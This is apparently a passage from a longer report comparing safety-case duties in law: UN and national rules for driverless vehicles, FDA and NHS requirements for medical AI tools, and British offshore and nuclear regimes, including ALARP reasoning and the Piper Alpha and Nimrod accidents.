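On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum of governments adopted its rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts that take much the same approach. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle designs before sale, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries that do not, such as the United States. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues the forum's documents.

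The law firm Sidley describes the January draft of GTR 26 in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In that draft, the safety case has to show that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. Suppose a company wants to run driverless minibuses in Porto. Its safety case would have to cover at least the following:

- the conditions in which the minibus may drive itself, such as central streets with limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, but not in fog;
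- the hazards in those conditions and how the company has reduced them, for example the risk that a standing passenger falls when the minibus brakes hard;
- the results of its tests on closed tracks, on public roads and in simulation;
- the reasons for trusting the simulations.

Engineers call the first item the operational design domain. It includes the road type, weather, light and other traffic the system should expect.

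Simulation gets particular attention because companies rely on it heavily. The Porto company could simulate a child running out from behind a parked van 100,000 times, but if the simulated car stopped faster on wet cobbles than a real one would, every result would be too favourable. A June amendment to the text of GTR 26, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, has manufacturers document what each simulation tool covers and identify its limits. Authorities can also ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if they doubt the company's evidence.

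The draft set no maximum crash rate. It required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", and that if the system could not avoid a collision, it aim to make it less severe. Sidley contrasts this with American vehicle standards, which must be specific and objective. A qualitative rule can cover situations nobody thought to write a test for, but two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

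### How good is a "competent and careful" driver?

The new rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human, UN News reports. Regulation 185 allows different ways of defining that standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that the UK proposed in May 2026. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determined the level of a competent and careful driver and how they applied it. They could use a reference driver or compare the system's behaviour with that of a careful person.

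The reference driver might be an imaginary person who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, this driver travels about 14 metres before braking and another 13 metres while braking. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the driver stops in time, so the Porto minibus should as well. At 20 metres, the driver would hit the pedestrian at about 36 km/h. A minibus that did the same would match the reference driver, even though a computer that reacted in 0.3 seconds could have stopped after 17 metres.

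A behaviour-based comparison might show fault earlier. A careful driver who sees children on the pavement slows down before any of them steps out, and so would not be doing 50 km/h when one does. The reference model does not include this precaution unless someone builds it in.

Officials were still arguing over basic definitions a month before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) includes a report of a May meeting where an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviours that a vehicle might encounter. Some experts asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects, and participants postponed the question.

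### What must the maker do after approval?

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the people, procedures and records through which it controls safety. In the draft that Sidley describes, the system covers development, production, deployment and the period after deployment, with regular independent audits, both internal and external. An authority can check whether the company investigates near misses and who has the power to stop a release, even though it cannot observe a vehicle in every situation the vehicle will meet.

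Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report these to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle must record data about its automated driving in a form that investigators can retrieve.

Crashes are rare, so a company would prefer to detect problems before they cause one. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), tested possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of crashes from normal driving and 0.5 is no better than chance, the gap to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are promising, but the records come from human drivers, and an automated system might keep a perfect gap and still crash for another reason,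 such as mistaking a white lorry for the sky.

The same list of documents shows that the forum still has much to do. Japan has asked it to look at "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Such systems depend less on detailed maps and may cost less to deploy, but they make it hard to explain a decision or find the cause of an accident. A company making a safety case for such a system can no longer make separate claims about its pedestrian detector and its route planner and test each one. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and amending the rules later.

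### Can a driverless vehicle keep learning?

Carmakers do not let regulated safety systems train themselves while customers are driving, according to a description of AI in vehicles in GlobalAutoRegs. If the Porto company retrains its model on six months of recordings, it must repeat validation and assessment for the new version and release it through the controlled process in UN Regulation No. 156, an older rule on software updates.

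This makes a safety case much easier to write, since the system on the road is the one the authority assessed. It also slows improvement. If a minibus has trouble with a new kind of electric scooter, the problem will continue until the company finishes the next version, though the company can restrict or suspend the service in the meantime.

### When do the UN rules become law?

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement on type approval. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless enough countries object. According to the United Nations notice, a country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from that date.

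Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals. Portugal might therefore have to accept a minibus design that the Swedish authority had approved. Switzerland asked in January whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities also applied to the receiving country. The UK's representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs. Mutual recognition saves every country from assessing the same safety case, but one weak assessment could affect all of them. Approval of a vehicle's design also does not determine whether a city or country lets driverless services operate on its roads.

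GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. The forum voted to establish it as a global text, but manufacturers do not have to obey it until a country writes it into national law. Each member is expected to start its own rule-making process. A country that decides it cannot adopt the text sends the forum a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In January, China's representative said that China's regulation was based on the draft and added more detailed provisions. In March, Sidley predicted that the United States would "almost certainly" not write the text into its regulations.

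The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the start of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology. This caution is sensible, since no authority has yet had to decide a real application under Regulation 185.

### Does Britain require approval for self-driving cars?

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles, designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Authorisation is separate from type approval, which a vehicle generally also needs.

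Each authorised vehicle must have a company that stays responsible for how it drives. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. A company that runs out of money can no longer fix its software, a problem that most AI laws ignore. The financial test reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a company that is sound in 2028 may be bankrupt by 2033. Ministers can then suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which protects other road users but may leave owners with a car that can no longer drive itself.

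The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that developers submit a safety case. The Act does not require one, but ministers can add that requirement through regulations. The Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or to withhold information that the authorities need. It also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform as a group, so officials may notice a decline that no single company would see in its own data.

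The government has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with small pilots under separate permits before then.

### Do American driverless cars need approval?

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. A carmaker can certify its own driverless car, as it would any other, if the car meets the ordinary safety standards. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need a federal exemption, because some of those standards assume a human driver. Federal officials can also investigate crashes and require a recall if they find a safety defect.

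States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires a company to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles before putting driverless cars on public roads. The same minibus could therefore need permission in San Francisco but not in some other American cities.

Federal policy has been moving towards fewer requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a January request for comments on "vestigial" standards, which may cost manufacturers money without making anyone safer. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, also began updating its guidance on automated driving in July. The updated guidance may include a chapter on safety cases, but it would be voluntary. The agency is taking comments on the topics until July 2027.

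### What would the SELF DRIVE Act change?

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) on 5 February 2026. The bill would require a safety case for automated driving across the United States, without creating a federal approval stage.

Under the bill, a manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system, or a vehicle containing one, until it had developed a safety case. NHTSA would have to issue a standard by the end of September 2027 requiring a safety case for each version of the system. If the agency missed that deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress. The bill does not define "version", so a company would have to work out whether a small software fix counted as one.

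The safety case would contain claims, arguments and evidence supporting the manufacturer's conclusion that its system posed no unreasonable risk. It would have to describe:

- the system's hardware and software, including back-up components;
- the conditions in which it can drive;
- the methods the company used to analyse hazards, and the results it required;
- how the system responds to possible crashes;
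- how it recognises the limits of its operating conditions and reacts to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses;
- the company's plan for dealing with cyberattacks.

The draft mistakenly cites paragraph (5) for the competencies manufacturers are to address. Those competencies are in paragraph (4), while paragraph (5) is about a report to Congress.

NHTSA could ask to see the safety case, but under the bill a company could start selling on its own conclusion that its system was safe, without waiting for the agency to read it. The agency could use its enforcement powers if it later found the argument poor, and a person injured by the vehicle could still sue. Companies would have to write down why they thought their systems were safe, which would be a real change from the present, but a smaller one if NHTSA seldom asked for the documents.

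| | Does a driverless car need permission before sale or use? | Is a safety case compulsory? | Who judges it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, once in force | Yes | Yes | The authority that approves the design |
| Britain, under the 2024 Act | Yes | Not in the Act itself, but regulations may require it | The transport secretary |
| United States now | Not federally, except for some unusual designs | Not federally | Mainly the maker |
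| United States under H.R. 7390 | Still no general federal approval | Yes, for each version | The maker, though NHTSA could ask to see it |

Companies would also have to report serious crashes, generally within 30 days, and their vehicles' mileage every three months. Regulators need both figures because ten crashes in 100,000 miles would be alarming but ten in 50 million might not be. But mileage reporting would end five years after the rule was issued, perhaps just as the first vehicles began to wear out.

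The bill would stop a state from banning the sale of a system whose maker had developed a safety case. States would keep control of traffic law, vehicle registration and insurance. The effect on permits such as California's is less clear, because they concern driving on public roads rather than sales. Companies would probably take that question to court.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill as of early December 2026. The bill's deadline for a rule setting up a national crash database was 30 September, so Congress would need to revise at least that date.

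### What does the FDA ask of a medical imaging tool?

In the United States, software that analyses medical scans generally counts as a medical device. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. These devices usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which the FDA can grant or refuse. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective.

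A hypothetical company in Boston makes a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves scans with signs of a bleed to the top of the radiologist's list. The company tests the tool on 500 old scans that show bleeding, and the tool flags 460 of them, or 92%. The company also measures false alarms and compares all the results with those of an older tool. Its application shows that the new tool is about as good as the older one, which may have reached the market by the same kind of comparison. This is evidence about safety, but the company does not have to present a complete safety case, which would start from the claim that the tool is acceptably safe in a particular hospital and work down to the evidence.

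After a year, the company wants to retrain the tool with scans from more hospitals. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. In 2022 Congress let companies avoid this by using a predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in its first application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

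The FDA expects a plan to have three parts. The first describes the specific changes, since a plan to make the tool "better over time" would be too vague. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the tool, test it and release the update. In the third, the company assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

Suppose the Boston company's plan allows it to retrain the tool on new types of scanner. Before release, each new version must flag at least 92% of all bleeds and at least 90% of those from each type of scanner, without raising more false alarms than before. The first retrained version flags 475 of 500 bleeds (95%), which meets the overall requirement. But it flags only 41 of the 50 bleeds from portable scanners (82%), so the company cannot release it under the plan.

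The company adds more portable scans to the training data and tries again. It tests the tool on a fresh set of scans, because reusing the same ones might produce a tool that does well only on those. The tool flags 46 of 50 bleeds from portable scanners and passes the other tests too, so the company can release the update. It records what it did so that FDA inspectors can check later. A sample of 50 is small, and the FDA might have asked for a larger one before it authorised the plan.

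Then a customer asks whether the tool could also find blocked arteries. The plan doesn't cover that new purpose, so the company would need a new application.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a company planned in its first assessment. But the FDA reviews the plan first and can require stricter limits, whereas the maker of the recruitment tool in Lyon assesses its own plan. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

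When the FDA accepts a change control plan, it accepts a method for deciding whether a later version of the tool is good enough. It does not determine that the tool will still work in 2035, and the plan does not have to predict how hospitals, patients or diseases will change.

### What is a clinical safety case in the NHS?

Two NHS standards in England explicitly require a safety case. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. Each must also argue, in a clinical safety case report, that the system is safe for a given use, in a given environment, at a defined point in its life.

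If a hospital in Leeds bought the Boston company's tool, the company would write the first report. It might list missing a small bleed as a hazard and cite its test results. The hospital would write the second report, which must cover how its staff work. Its radiologists might start to assume that a scan near the bottom of the list is clear. At night, with one radiologist on duty, a patient whose bleed the tool had missed could wait for hours. The hospital could set a maximum waiting time for every scan, and its safety case would explain why that was enough.

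When the retrained version arrives, the company has to review the hazards and update its safety case. The hospital then checks whether its own safety argument still holds. Better detection might create a new problem if the tool now flags so many old, harmless bleeds that urgent cases get lost among them. An American change control plan would not cover this local problem unless the company had thought of it.

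The NHS treats both standards as mandatory. They are information standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which originally required organisations only to "have regard to" such standards. Parliament passed legislation in 2022 to make this a duty to comply, and in 2025 to bring IT suppliers within the scheme. It is uncertain how far those changes already apply to these two standards, so for many suppliers the most direct obligation probably comes from their contract with the NHS. The 2018 versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, still seem to be current, although NHS England has been reviewing both.

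The tool must also meet medical-device law, which is a separate process. No regulator has to accept either report before the hospital switches the tool on, so enforcement is the weak point. NHS organisations' replies to freedom-of-information requests, published in 2025, suggested that many of the digital tools they used lacked full paperwork under the two standards.

### What is an "L-plate" for medical AI?

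The National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the UK's medical-device regulator set up in 2025, recommended that medical AI tools get permission in stages, instead of through a single decision covering all their uses from the first day. The approach is similar to Britain's treatment of learner drivers, who may drive only under supervision. The government accepted the idea in October 2026.

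The first stage for the brain-scan tool might cover three hospitals, where a radiologist would read every scan within an hour, whatever the tool found. If the tool did well for a year, the regulator could let more hospitals use it or relax the time limit. This is only an illustration, because the government still has to turn the recommendation into working rules.

Staged permission lets regulators gather evidence that exists only after people start using a tool. For example, a test on old scans cannot show whether tired radiologists trust the tool too much. Staged permission also lets a regulator approve a useful product for limited settings when it might otherwise have to refuse it or approve it too widely. However, supervision may fade while it is still officially required, or hospitals may come to depend on the tool so much that nobody wants to withdraw permission. The plan's success will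 therefore depend largely on what a tool must achieve to pass each stage, and on whether hospitals must stop using it if it fails.

### Do any of these laws look years ahead?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs EU type approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closest of these laws to requiring a long-term safety case. The manufacturer must document that its automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk "during the ADS lifetime". Under a strict reading, the Porto company would have to argue before approval that a minibus would still be safe in its twelfth year.

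An authority could also accept a more modest argument, that the company will notice problems and deal with them in time. The company might show that it inspects the sensors every six months, tests every update and can take the minibuses off the road within an hour. It would not have to predict what the software will look like in year twelve. The regulation does not appear to specify a number of years, which makes this more modest reading more likely. The company would still have to justify its arrangements at the start, rather than only promise to monitor.

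The other laws mostly require a safety case for the current version and continuing work to keep that case true. The UN rules extend safety management and monitoring over the life of the vehicles. The NHS reports explicitly cover one point in a system's life. H.R. 7390 would require a new safety case for each version, but the contents it lists for that case don't include ageing sensors or how long the maker will support the vehicle. If the maker closed down, its last safety case would describe software that nobody was maintaining.

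These cases are possible largely because the products work in limited settings. The Porto company can list the streets its minibuses use, count the pedestrians on them, and compare the minibuses with human drivers on the same streets. It also has a fairly safe fallback, since a minibus can usually slow down and stop in fog. The brain-scan tool takes one kind of image and only reorders a list, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot list its uses in this way, and often cannot tell when a user has given it a task it was never tested on.

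Such limits restrict where and how a product works, but the setting can still change. Five years after approval, the minibuses might be on the same Porto streets, under the same speed limit, but among delivery robots that did not exist when the company wrote its safety case. The hospital might have replaced its scanners, or begun to treat older patients whose brains look different on a scan. The product would still appear to meet the limits in the original approval, so the company or the hospital has to notice such changes.

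## How do nuclear and offshore laws design a safety-case duty, and does it work?

In Britain, a company may not run an offshore oil or gas platform until a regulator has accepted its safety case. A company that runs a nuclear reactor needs a site licence, which requires safety cases from construction to demolition. Both duties are decades old, and both let regulators refuse permission, which most AI laws do not. It is unclear whether these duties prevent accidents, because no study appears to have separated the effect of safety cases from that of other changes in these industries. One military safety case missed the fault that killed 14 people.

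### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

A reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire in 1957. Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites two years later, and formal safety cases followed in the 1960s.

The offshore industry had no safety-case duty until after 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea and 167 people died. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover that was not gas-tight. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas escaped and ignited, and the fire then burst the pipelines carrying gas from neighbouring platforms.

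Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the operator, Occidental, was badly prepared for a major emergency and that government inspections had been superficial. The law contained many detailed rules about equipment, but it did not require anyone to work out how a large fire might spread and whether the crew could survive it. Cullen recommended that every operator do this in a safety case and submit it to the regulator. In 1992 the government made regulations requiring this. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, whose job included promoting oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

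The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. They now also cover offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production.

### One platform, from design to dismantling

Suppose a company in Aberdeen is designing a gas platform that will start production on 1 June 2028 and close in about 2050.

The duty falls on the platform's operator, here the Aberdeen company, or on the owner in the case of a mobile drilling rig. Naming one duty holder makes it harder for contractors to blame each other. If the company sells the platform in 2040, the buyer takes over the duty along with the accepted safety case. The firm with the government licence to extract the gas must make sure the operator is capable of running the platform.

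The company first sends the regulator a notification of its design, early enough to act on any comments. Moving the sleeping quarters away from the gas equipment costs little on paper but far more once the installation is at sea. The safety case itself is due at least six months before production starts, which here means by 1 December 2027. If the regulator has not accepted it by June 2028, the company cannot start production until it does.

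In its safety case, the company must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess how likely and how serious each one is, and show that suitable measures will control it. For a gas leak at the compressor, it might describe the detectors, the valves that cut off the gas, and a wall that would hold back a fire while people escaped. It must also show that its management system can keep the platform within the law and that it has arranged proper audits. The company only has to address these matters as far as it reasonably can at the time, so it doesn't have to predict what equipment it will install in 2040.

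The company must have an independent verifier examine anything, including software, whose failure could cause a major accident or make one worse. A verifier may not check work it was responsible for. The checks start with the design and continue for as long as the platform exists. However, the verifier reports to the company and has no veto. The company must record any doubts the verifier has about the checking scheme and take appropriate action on the verifier's reports.

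HSE's enforcement guidance on an earlier version of the rules, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, describes acceptance of a safety case as a matter of professional judgement. Broadly, acceptance means the regulator is satisfied that the platform should be safe enough if the company does what it has described. It does not certify that every valve works, and the company remains responsible.

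Once the regulator has accepted the case, the company commits an offence if it fails to follow the safety procedures in it. It has a defence if following them would have been dangerous and there was no time to revise the case. The Aberdeen company cannot materially change its safety case until the regulator accepts the change. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, an AI developer can weaken its framework without approval.

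A material change is likely to be one that alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case, according to HSE guidance reproduced by the trade body OEUK. Adding a second compressor would probably qualify, and halving the maintenance crew might, because the guidance includes changes in management. Replacing a worn pump with an identical one probably would not. The company makes the first decision about whether a change is material. OEUK admits that this can be difficult and encourages companies to consult the regulator.

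The company must review the safety case within five years of acceptance and at least every five years after that, and send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing each review. HSE says the purpose is to give confidence that the case "continues to be fundamentally sound". The regulator can also demand a review or a revision at any other time. If it does not accept the revision the company then submits, it can suspend the safety case, and the platform has to stop operating.

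Dismantling the platform creates its own hazards, such as cutting and lifting thousands of tonnes of steel. The company must submit a revised safety case at least three months before dismantling starts and wait for acceptance. It therefore makes the detailed argument about dismantling shortly before 2050, when it knows the platform's condition.

### Nuclear licences and the ten-year review

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). A nuclear licence-holder has to justify safety separately at each stage, whereas offshore, one main document develops over a platform's life. ONR guidance lists conditions that require documents before construction, design changes, commissioning, later modifications and decommissioning. ONR can stop a project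 from moving to the next stage until it is satisfied with the safety argument for that stage.

Licence Condition 15 requires periodic reviews of the safety case. ONR's inspection guide describes several tiers of review, from annual checks to exceptional reviews after an incident. The fullest is the periodic safety review, typically held every ten years. The operator re-examines the plant's systems, then considers its planned operation and the rest of its life, including clean-out and decommissioning. International guidance also calls for the operator to compare an old plant with modern standards and study how its parts are ageing.

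This forward look is closer to a long-term safety case than anything in current AI law. If a reactor had its review in 2028 and was due to close in 2045, the operator would have to consider 17 more years of operation and then the clean-up. But it could leave some questions until the next full review, due in 2038. The ten-year interval comes from guidance and practice, while the licence condition itself only requires adequate arrangements for periodic review.

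A safety case can stop being valid between these reviews, as happened at Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland. Its reactors had cores of graphite bricks, which crack with age. In 2018 inspections of one reactor suggested about 370 cracks, above the limit of 350 in the safety case then in force. The reactor stayed shut until 2020, when ONR accepted a new case that allowed about six more months of operation. The station closed permanently in January 2022. Here the safety case set a numerical limit that inspectors could check, and the operator stopped running the reactor when it exceeded that limit.

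Periodic reviews can also be done badly. In its annual report, published in October 2026, ONR said the periodic safety review at Sizewell B, England's newest working reactor, needed improvements, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). In the same report, ONR considered the industry as a whole to be operating safely.

The licence-holder must make plans for decommissioning and justify their safety. ONR can order the work to start or stop, and the licence-holder needs ONR's consent to resume after a stop. Disposal of the radioactive waste falls under separate rules, which cover a much longer period.

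### Why do American reactor licences look different?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally set more specific technical rules. For example, applicants have had to show that if a conventional reactor lost its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). A British regulator would be more likely to ask the operator to justify its own limit and explain why it could not reasonably do better. ONR has safety assessment principles to guide its inspectors, but does not intend them as design standards.

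The American and British systems overlap. American applicants also estimate the chance of severe accidents, and British inspectors often compare a plant with established good practice. Both regulators can refuse permission. The American rules make it easier to tell whether a company has complied, but a company could follow them all and still overlook a hazard that no rule covers. The British approach can handle an unusual design more easily, if the regulator employs people who can judge it.

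An American reactor licence lasts up to 40 years. Congress chose that limit mainly for economic reasons, not because reactors wear out at that age. The NRC can then renew the licence for up to 20 years at a time. To extend a licence from 2034 to 2054, an operator has to show that it will manage the effects of ageing throughout those years. The reactor vessel's steel, for instance, becomes more brittle as neutrons strike it, so the operator must calculate whether it will still be tough enough in 2054.

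That is an argument made in advance about a stated period, here 20 years, as a long-term safety case requires. But its scope is narrow. It concentrates on long-lived parts that do not move, such as the vessel, pipes and concrete, because routine maintenance is supposed to cover pumps and other moving parts. The renewal process also does not revisit most of the original design.

| | Offshore platform in Britain | Reactor in Britain | Reactor in the United States |
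|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Accepted safety case | Site licence, with further permissions at later stages | Licence |
| Main approach | Company justifies its own measures | Company justifies its own measures | Company shows that it meets the NRC's rules |
| Full review | At least every five years | About every ten years | None at a fixed interval, but ageing review at renewal |
| Period covered | No stated number of years | Remaining life, at each full review | Up to 20 years, for ageing parts at renewal |

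Between renewals, the NRC relies on inspections and can impose new requirements when it learns of a problem. It generally has to show that a new requirement would substantially improve safety and be worth the cost. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a complete revision of the NRC's regulations, so these details may change. The final rules are due in November 2026.

### How safe is safe enough?

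British operators must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The employer may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the court as putting the burden of showing this on the employer.

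HSE also uses numerical limits, which it explains in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It usually treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company can run the risk only if it is ALARP. A job with a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 would be within the limit for workers, but the employer would still have to look for reasonable ways to make it safer. These figures are guidelines and do not appear in the Health and Safety at Work Act.

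HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example of how to decide what is reasonable. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over its whole life is 1 in 4,000. HSE multiplies that chance by the number of people and by the value it places on preventing each harm, using 2003 prices:

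| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend no more than £9,283 to remove this risk. Under ALARP it must spend more, and it can refuse only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the most the company would probably have to spend is about £93,000.

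The company would have to build a blast wall that removed the risk if it cost £60,000, but at £150,000 it could argue that the wall was not reasonably practicable. If the explosion were really three times as likely, the benefit would be about £28,000 and the ceiling about £280,000, so the company would have to build the £150,000 wall. HSE warns that estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three, so it would not find the company's argument convincing without better evidence.

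The calculation therefore depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident, which is usually the least certain number for a rare disaster. HSE does not let companies rely on the calculation alone. They cannot use it to justify an intolerable risk or, in most cases, to avoid established good practice. The factor is also partly a matter of choice, because HSE says it has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross. It reports starting points of 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

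The method gives future lives more weight than an ordinary business calculation would. HSE's checklist discounts safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year, so preventing a death 50 years from now counts for nearly half as much as preventing one today. At the 3.5% rate that applies to costs, it would count for about 18% as much. HSE advises caution when a decision not to act depends on discounting over more than 50 years.

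The numerical targets in ONR's existing principles are under review. One is a chance of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year of an accident that kills 100 or more people. In a consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed replacing these targets with "risk indicators", and it expected to publish the final version in December. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the government commissioned to speed up new nuclear projects, argued that ministers should define tolerable risk instead of leaving it to regulators. The government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

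There is a good argument for letting ministers set the limit on acceptable risk, since how much risk the public should bear for cheaper electricity is a political question. But a minister who wants a power station built might choose a limit that allows it. Parliament separated safety regulation from energy promotion for a similar reason after the Piper Alpha disaster.

### What can accident records show?

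No accident on a British offshore installation since Piper Alpha in 1988 has killed nearly as many people. Supporters of safety cases often cite this, but disasters on that scale were also rare before the 1992 regulations. Severe nuclear accidents are rarer still. If a country's reactors had run for a combined 1,500 years without one, the rule of thumb used for the ward robot's 3,000 trials would show only that the chance of one was probably below 1 in 500 a year for each reactor. Regulators want the chance to be many times lower.

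Oil and gas leaks are more useful to count because they are common and a large one can lead to an explosion. Cullen's inquiry led to a national database of offshore leaks. Researchers can use such records to find out which equipment fails and what people were doing at the time. The Norwegian engineer Jan Erik Vinnem, for example, found that more than half the significant leaks he studied on Norwegian platforms happened in connection with work on the equipment. That suggests a safety case should cover how people carry out maintenance as thoroughly as it covers the strength of the pipes.

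The effect of the safety-case law is much harder to measure from the records. After Piper Alpha, companies were also installing better shutdown valves, replacing old platforms and reducing the number of people on board. The rules on which leaks to report have also changed. Every operator had to comply at roughly the same time, so there were no similar British platforms without safety cases to use as a comparison. Norway is a possible comparison, but its regulators, unions and equipment also differ from Britain's.

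The number of leaks can also rise or fall sharply without any change in the law. HSE counted 61 of the more serious leaks in 2008–09 and 85 the following year, an increase of 39%. The industry then ran a campaign to halve the number of leaks, which fell substantially. Management attention might explain the fall, although random year-to-year variation probably contributed to both the rise and the fall.

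Between 2004 and 2007, HSE examined nearly 100 offshore installations with accepted safety cases and found widespread weaknesses in how companies maintained their safety-critical equipment. An operator could therefore have an accepted safety case while the equipment it depended on was deteriorating. The safety case may still have helped, because it gave inspectors a list of the equipment that mattered most.

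A better study would score the quality of many safety cases when companies submitted them, then compare leaks at those installations over the next ten years, adjusting for age and size. Even that would not fully separate the effect of a good safety case from the effect of a careful company, since careful companies probably write better safety cases.

### How did the Nimrod safety case fail?

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. This hazard had been part of the design for decades.

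The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work and delivered the safety case in 2004. A ministry team managed the project, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report, the Nimrod Review.

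Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE handed over its work with more than 40% of the hazards still open and about another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. The ministry's team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ supported it without examining it as an independent adviser should have. He believed that a careful safety case would have found the danger and that the deaths were avoidable.

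The ministry was also poorly placed to judge the safety case, because it needed the aircraft in Afghanistan. No outside regulator had to accept the case before the fleet could fly. The government set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010, though it is still part of the ministry.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to have the people who operated the equipment write them instead of outside consultants. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start by thinking about danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence and others later considered risk cases and rejected them.

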